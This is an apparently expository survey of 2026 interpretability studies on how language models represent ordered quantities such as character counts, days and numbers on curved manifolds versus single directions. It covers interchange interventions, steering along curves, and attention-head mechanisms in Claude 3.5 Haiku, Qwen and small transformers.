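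*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even a small linear map can connect causally unrelated features so that together they behave like the variable in the causal model. With a more flexible map, researchers could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. It is therefore important to try the same kind of map with rival causal models and with networks that can't do the task. If it succeeds equally well with those, its success with the preferred model is weak evidence that the network uses that model's structure.

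*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) combines several of these precautions. It uses a linear subspace and counts only the improvement over random subspaces and over a swap that doesn't depend on the proposed mechanism. It also tests whether subspaces learned for one kind of context work for another, and whether the subspaces for reporting a fact and for reasoning with it have separate effects. A map that only fit its training examples would probably fail these last two tests.

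A strict map will miss some variables that a network uses. Suppose again that a network encodes line length as +z in prose and −z in computer code. A linear swap from prose into code would transfer the length with the wrong sign. *Parasite Features* recommends trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail. Here the researcher could let the map's sign depend on the kind of text, which adds far less freedom than a general nonlinear map would, and then repeat the same controls.

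## Whether models compute with the whole curve or with one direction

An interchange intervention can show that a network uses a subspace without showing how much of the subspace it uses. If a variable traces a curve through six dimensions, later layers might depend on the whole curve or only on its projection onto one direction. On the parabola (z, z²), for example, a layer that reads only the first coordinate gets z exactly and doesn't use the curvature.

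*On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (Hindupur, Fel and Ba, 2026) names two views of such curves. The crystal-like view treats the curve as a single object, and an intervention has to follow its shape. The clay-like view holds that different operations use different parts of the curve. One operation may flatten the curve onto a line, and another may use what is left at right angles to that line. To change "Monday" to "Thursday", a researcher who takes the crystal-like view would move the activity round the curve. A researcher who takes the clay-like view would work out which operation needs to change and edit only the part that operation uses.

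### Line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed evidence for the crystal-like view is the character-counting study by Gurnee and colleagues. Language models train on many texts with lines of limited width, such as old emails and source code, so they have to predict where lines end. The input doesn't give the width or the current character count. In the study's main example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. Adding "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. To decide, it needs the count so far, the width, the difference between them, and the length of the word it is about to write.

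To get text with known correct line breaks, the researchers removed the original breaks from a collection of prose and added new ones at line widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five. By the third line of a text, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

The average vectors for the 150 counts don't lie on a straight line, even though the study's linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. It took six principal components to cover 95% of the vectors' variance.

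Gurnee and colleagues found the same curve in a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers, with ten million features. Ten of these features responded to the count, each over its own range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters. The ranges overlapped, so two features were usually active at once. The researchers compare them to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when an animal is in a particular spot. When they rebuilt the activity from these ten features alone, the averages followed the original curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction, so the features and the curve are two descriptions of the same activity.

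Several attention heads in the first layer produce this curve together. Each roughly estimates the count by multiplying the number of tokens since the last line break by an average token length of about four characters, then correcting for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output moves almost along a straight line, and the outputs add up to a curve. Five of these heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

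### Rotating one curve against another

The model represents the current count at the current token and the line width at earlier line breaks. The representations of line width lie on a second curve. Attention heads compare the count with the line width by computing a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token. The inner product of a query and a key is a score that determines how strongly the current token draws on the earlier one.

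If the count i and the width k were each a single number, the score would essentially be their product. A count of 45 would score 45 × 50 = 2,250 in a 50-character line and 45 × 100 = 4,500 in a 100-character line, although only the 50-character line is nearly full. Now suppose that both quantities lie on a circle, at 2° per character, and that the head turns the count forward by 10°, or five characters. The score becomes

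cos(2(i + 5 − k)°)

which is highest when five characters remain, whatever the width. A count of 45 now scores 1 in the 50-character line and −0.17 in the 100-character line.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real curves, which they call boundary heads. Each one lines up a count with a slightly larger width. The dimensions beyond two make the match more precise. A count of 20 in a 50-character line still scores 0.64 on a flat circle, but it would score 0.39 on the five-dimensional ring used earlier to explain the ripples.

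A single boundary head gives similar outputs at different distances from the end of the line, so it could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. The model uses sets of about three heads with different offsets, and their outputs add up to a two-dimensional curve on which all the distances are well separated.

This mechanism is the best reason to think the shape of the counting curve matters. A linear map can slide a curve along itself only if the curve has a suitable shape. Curves made of pure waves, such as the ring, have one, but most curves that bend this much don't. The model's curve comes close to being made of pure waves, since waves explained at most 10% less of the variance in its count vectors than the same number of principal components did.

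The model rotates curves at an earlier stage of the task, but the last step relies on something close to two straight lines. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in two nearly perpendicular subspaces, and both curves are only moderately bent. Whether the word fits depends on which number is larger, so a flat boundary is enough to separate the two cases. On real text, this boundary ranked a random line break above a random other token about 91% of the time.

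### Changing the count and distracting the counter

When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the main components of the counting curve at one early layer, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also changed the count in the aluminum example by replacing the average vector for 42 with the average for another count, at three neighbouring layers and the last two tokens. They kept the earlier token's count six lower so that the two counts agreed. Making this change within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

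These experiments show that the model uses the subspace. But substituting an average moves the activity to another point on the curve in all six dimensions at once, so it can't show whether fewer dimensions would have been enough. The evidence that the model uses the whole curve comes from the weights of the boundary heads.

The explanation also helped the researchers find inputs that mislead the model. They found that some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which in listings of changes to source code marks a place where it can make sense to restart the count. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line made the heads attend to it as well as to the previous line break, and disrupted the model's prediction of a new line. The researchers call this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer.

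They then tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most moderately changed the probability of a line break, originally 0.79, and a line break usually remained the most likely next token. A few strings reduced the probability a lot, and most of these, such as ">>" and "||", are common in code. Strings that diverted more of the counting heads' attention also tended to have larger effects. This evidence is useful because the researchers didn't edit the activity, which avoids the usual worry about creating unnatural vectors.

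### Probes for the wrong quantities

Gurnee and colleagues had first tried to explain line breaking with probes and interventions alone, which they report "turned out poorly". They attribute this partly to training probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of the current position and the line width. They also didn't know that they had to distinguish the count from the width, or that the width would be present only at line breaks, and they started with probes that assumed a single direction.

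The crosscoder's features eventually led the researchers to the right quantities. Dozens of features seemed related to new lines, but reading the texts that activated them didn't show how they differed. The differences became clear only when the researchers measured each feature's response in text wrapped at known widths.

Someone who doesn't assume what the basic units are still has to decide which variable to plot. In this study, the variables came from a dictionary of candidate units (features), but the comparison between count and width was easier to describe with curves. The researchers regard the two descriptions as complementary. They call the drawback of using features alone a "complexity tax", since the features break one simple rotation into many separate interactions.

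### Open models and other ordered quantities

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar curves in several open models. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested whether each model predicted the line breaks.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² for the count | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 93.9% |
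| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7% of the breaks, far fewer than the smaller Pythia-410m, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, SAE features also responded to particular ranges of the character count, such as those around 62 or 69.

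T-Tech replicated the curve but not the computation, since it didn't intervene on the activity or look for boundary heads. Every document was wrapped at the same width, so the number of characters remaining is always the width minus the count, and a probe for one is also a probe for the other. In the better models, the curve goes round once in about 155 characters, which T-Tech connects with the line length. But the averages cover only 150 counts, so any curve that goes round about once would give a similar figure. Wrapping text at several widths would help with both problems.

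Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* provides causal evidence from a small transformer trained to predict line breaks at one fixed width. The model began predicting accurately at about the same point in training as the counting curve appeared. Deleting the counting subspace had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve took shape.

Results for other ordered quantities are mixed. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* examines bracket nesting depth, indentation in Python, positions in tables and number size in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B. For bracket depth and table columns, one component explained more than 90% of the variance among the averages. Indentation needed two or three components. Number size needed four or five, and its averages showed no clear order.

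Two findings weaken the bracket result. In Gemma-2-2B, the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical and only the vector for depth 0 differed clearly, so the main component may mostly separate "no open brackets" from "some". Probes for depth were at least 99% accurate on the training data but only 53 to 57% accurate on new data.

The same study looked for heads that twist these curves. Its twist score is 1 minus the correlation between the distances among the averages before and after a head's query weights act on them. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B and 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models, and the highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-4B kept the values in order. For the size of numbers, the highest score in Qwen3-4B was 0.72, but the order was lost. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a head does anything useful with the curve. The score also doesn't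 include the keys, so it can't show whether a head lines up one curve with another, as the boundary heads do.

Finally, the researchers swapped the three main dimensions of each curve between tokens with different values. This reduced probe accuracy at least 28 times as much as swapping random dimensions did. The workshop abstract calls this causal confirmation, but the experiment measured probe accuracy, and the paper notes that the model's behaviour might not depend on the subspace.

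*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) looked for one general direction for "more" in a pretrained language model and found that each ordered concept tested had its own subspace. The order was clearest for adjectives of size, with words such as "enormous" and "gigantic" at one end.

### Steering along the curve

If the crystal-like view is right, moving activity along a curve should work better than moving it in a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged its activity at layer 28 for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

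They also fitted a curve through the model's outputs. When the answer is Friday, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and a little to Thursday and Saturday, so the outputs for the seven days form a loop too. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for days, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between the activity vectors matched distances along the output curve less well, with a correlation of 0.36 for ages.

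To steer from one value to another, the researchers replaced the model's activity with each of 50 points along a path. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's most likely answer passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. The answer tends to jump between days that aren't neighbours when the path is a straight line, and the researchers call this teleportation. In the demonstration that accompanies Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the straight path also moves probability to tokens that aren't days.

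A flat circle wouldn't produce the jump by itself. Suppose the model scores each day by the inner product of the activity with that day's vector. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, Tuesday and Wednesday would score 0.20, while Monday and Thursday would score 0.05, so the days in between would still score highest. If the seven vectors were all at right angles, Monday and Thursday would score 0.5 and the other days zero, and the answer would jump from Monday to Thursday. In this simple picture, the jump comes from the extra dimensions that make the days more distinct.

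Wurgaft and colleagues measured how natural the outputs were by their distance from the output curve. The distance between two probability distributions p and q is −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero if they are the same. They added up the distances along each path, so lower totals are better:

| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
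| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the totals for the curve were 2.8 times lower.

They also worked backwards from a path along the output curve, searching for activity that would produce it. For days, the resulting path followed the activity curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24. They searched within 32 principal components of the model's natural activity, which must have helped keep the paths close to the curve.

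The curve can come from patterns in the prompt rather than regularities in the training text. In another experiment, the prompts were long random walks on a 5 × 5 grid with an arbitrary word at each position. The model's activity formed a surface that matched the grid, and steering along one of the surface's coordinates moved the predictions horizontally on the grid but not vertically.

These results show that the straight line is a poor route through the intermediate values, but they are less informative about whether the model computes with the curve. Both paths start and end at the same average vectors, so a researcher who only wants to change Monday to Thursday gets the same result from either. Layer 28 is also near the end of a 32-layer model, and the variable is the answer itself, so the shape of the activity may largely reflect the shape of the output the model is about to produce.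 Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't steered any variable that the model uses only to work out an answer.

Their experiment with a video model has a similar problem. A recurrent network learned to predict pictures of a car on a hill, and distances along its activity curve and its output curve had a correlation of 0.99. But the researchers calculated the "output" distribution over positions from the distances between activity vectors, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed. The predicted pictures are better evidence. When the researchers moved the activity along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill, whereas moving it along a straight line produced a blurred or ambiguously placed car.

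Wurgaft and colleagues propose that positions along such curves are the right units for causal analysis. An unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any network, and fitting the curve to natural activity could help by limiting what the map can do. This restriction is sensible, but some computations may need less information than the position on a curve provides.

### Comparing two numbers in Qwen

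Number comparison seems to be one of them. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The model's activity for numbers lies on a curve, but the researchers could change its answers by swapping activity along single directions. They describe the computation as follows:

1. The model encodes the size of each number along a direction at that number's position.
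2. An attention head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the position of the second, where it arrives along a new direction.
3. The two sizes add up in the residual stream and so specify a point in a plane. The two directions are almost at right angles, with a cosine of −0.08.
4. Neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges. Neurons in layer 15 combine these results into an answer that holds for the whole range.

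A single direction at layer 15 then encodes which of the two positions holds the larger number.

In one test, the researchers ran the model on 99 and 61 and copied the activity along the first number's direction into a run on 12 and 61. The model then answered 12, so it had treated the first number as the larger and output the number in that position. The table shows how often this kind of swap produced the predicted first digit.

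| What they swapped | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| One direction at the changed number, layer 13 | 94.0% | 79.0% |
| The whole vector at the changed number, layer 13 | 7.2% | 98.0% |
| The plane for both numbers, layer 14 | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| The whole vector at the second number, layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |

The 94.0%, apparently the best result for a single direction, has the warning sign that Makelov and colleagues described, because swapping the entire vector had the predicted effect only 7.2% of the time. The researchers who got this result also found the direction with Distributed Alignment Search, which can overfit even when it learns a single direction. With 16 training examples, one fit scored 100% on those examples and 68.8% on new ones, so they used 128 training examples.

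The evidence for the plane is more convincing, because swapping two dimensions out of 3,584 does nearly as well as swapping the whole vector. The direction for the second number is the top principal component, so the researchers didn't choose it for its effect on the answer. They also traced the later steps to particular neurons, and holding 12 neurons fixed greatly reduced the effect of swapping the plane.

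When the researchers copied the whole vector for the second number from a run on 71 and 89 into a run on 71 and 52, the model answered 59, which has the first digit of 52 and the last digit of 89. When they copied only the direction for size, it answered 52. Across all test cases, swapping the whole layer 13 vector at the second number produced the right complete number 11.5% of the time, compared with 78.5% for swapping only the direction. The direction seems to encode the number's size but not its digits.

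The same approach worked less well with three numbers. Swaps along the three size directions shifted the model's output probabilities but changed too few answers for the researchers to use the same score. The model appears to record, at the position of each later number, whether that number is the largest so far, and to combine these records at the end.

Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to ordered quantities that don't repeat, which excludes days and months. Their swaps show that these directions are enough to change the answer, but not that the model needs them. Neurons in layer 14 also divide the plane into local regions before those in layer 15 produce a general answer, so the comparison involves more than a single reading along one line.

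### Separating order from identity

Hindupur, Fel and Ba study the running maximum in a model small enough that they can separate the parts of the curve exactly. The model takes up to 100 numbers between 1 and 1,000 and outputs the largest so far at each step. It is right more than 99.9% of the time. Each number has a learned vector with 128 entries, and a single attention layer uses these vectors directly as queries and keys. An output table then converts the layer's result into a number.

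The model must find the largest number and report which number it is. The simplest arrangement for finding the largest puts all the vectors on one ray from the origin, with larger numbers further out. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 lie at distances 1, 2 and 4, every query gives its highest score to 3. But the vectors then differ only in length, so the same entry in the output table fits all of them best, and the model would always give the same answer. To identify the number, the model must also use vectors that differ in direction.

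That something doesn't have to be a curve. Suppose number i has the vector (i, 1) and the output table has the entry (2j, −j²) for number j. The score is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

which is highest when j = i. All the vectors lie on a straight line that misses the origin. The trained model nevertheless formed a curve, and did so even with a different kind of output layer that can identify numbers on a ray. The need to identify numbers therefore doesn't explain the bend.

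In the trained model, the first principal component explained 70% of the variance and increased almost perfectly with the number. The researchers call this the order component and everything at right angles to it the readout component. With p as the order direction, the vector for number i is

Eᵢ = aᵢp + rᵢ

where aᵢ gives the number's place in the order and rᵢ is the rest.

Suppose that a sequence contains 500 and that a later token is 650. The researchers replace part of the vector for 500 with the matching part from 800. If they replace the order component, the model should rank the token as 800 but the output table should still map it to 500, so the model should keep reporting 500 after 650 appears. If they replace the readout component, the model should report 800 until 650 appears and then report 650.

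| What they swapped | Order transferred | Identity transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Order component | 40% | Under 1% |
| Readout component | Under 3% | 92% |

Swapping the whole vector transferred both almost perfectly. The order swap succeeded only 40% of the time, mainly because attention was spread over several tokens. The altered token usually got the highest attention score, but the output didn't always follow the highest score. In another test, the researchers replaced the largest number with a decoy that was smaller by ten, then gave the decoy the original number's order component. The model output the decoy 87% of the time.

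Swapping the second principal component or random directions transferred neither order nor identity. These swaps moved the activity by only 2.2 and 1.1 on average, compared with 12.5 for the order component, so they aren't matched controls. Swapping the readout component is better evidence that the effects are specific, because it strongly affects a different part of the answer.

A linear probe predicted the number with an R² of 0.981, but the cosine between its weights and the order direction was only 0.216, an angle of about 78°. A researcher who shifted activations along the probe's weights to make the number larger would mostly be changing something else. The difference between the average vectors for the larger and smaller halves of the numbers was much closer to the order direction, with a cosine of 0.988.

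### Whether the operation explains the difference

The running-maximum model gives direct evidence that the way attention scores are computed affects whether a model has an order direction. When Hindupur and colleagues replaced the inner product in the attention score with a measure based on the distance between vectors, the order direction disappeared. The first component then explained only 2.7% of the variance and no longer followed the numbers, although the model was still right 96.3% of the time. Changing the output layer instead left the order direction intact.

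The same idea explains much of the difference between the large models. An attention score that multiplies two numbers is good for finding the largest, because the largest key always scores highest, but it is bad for detecting that two numbers are nearly equal. Claude 3.5 Haiku has to detect this near the end of a line, and rotating one curve against another makes that possible. Qwen also compares two numbers, but it first brings them to the same position, where MLP neurons, which can work with sums of two directions, compare them. Haiku's final decision about whether a word fits has the same form, with both quantities at one position in a nearly flat arrangement. On this account, a model needs the curve when the operation depends on how close two values are, and can use a single direction when it depends only on which is larger.

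This fits the results so far, but the studies also differ in the model, the layer, the variable and the definition of success. Wurgaft and colleagues count a path as better if the intermediate outputs look natural, while in the comparison study success means only that the final answer changes. Both results could come from a single model, because a straight-line swap could change the model's answer about which number is larger even if stopping halfway produced strange outputs.

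These studies also don't establish how common the clay-like arrangement is in large models. Swapping whole vectors in Qwen produced mixed answers such as 59, which suggests that order and identity are partly separate there too, but the researchers didn't swap everything except the order direction, as they did in the small model. To test whether the boundary heads in Haiku need the whole curve, one could change only the largest of the count's six components, then only the other five. If the heads do need the whole curve, neither change should move the line break correctly.

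Testing two operations on the same activity would be more informative. Other researchers have reported that language models add numbers using a helix. One could give Qwen the same pair of numbers with an instruction either to add or to compare them, placing the instruction first so that it can affect how the model processes the numbers. If the operation explains the difference, swapping the size direction should change the comparison but not produce the correct new sum, while swapping the position on the helix should change the sum. Steering also remains untested for concepts without a natural order or an obvious set of answers, such as a model's tendency to flatter. Nobody yet knows what curve to follow for these concepts.
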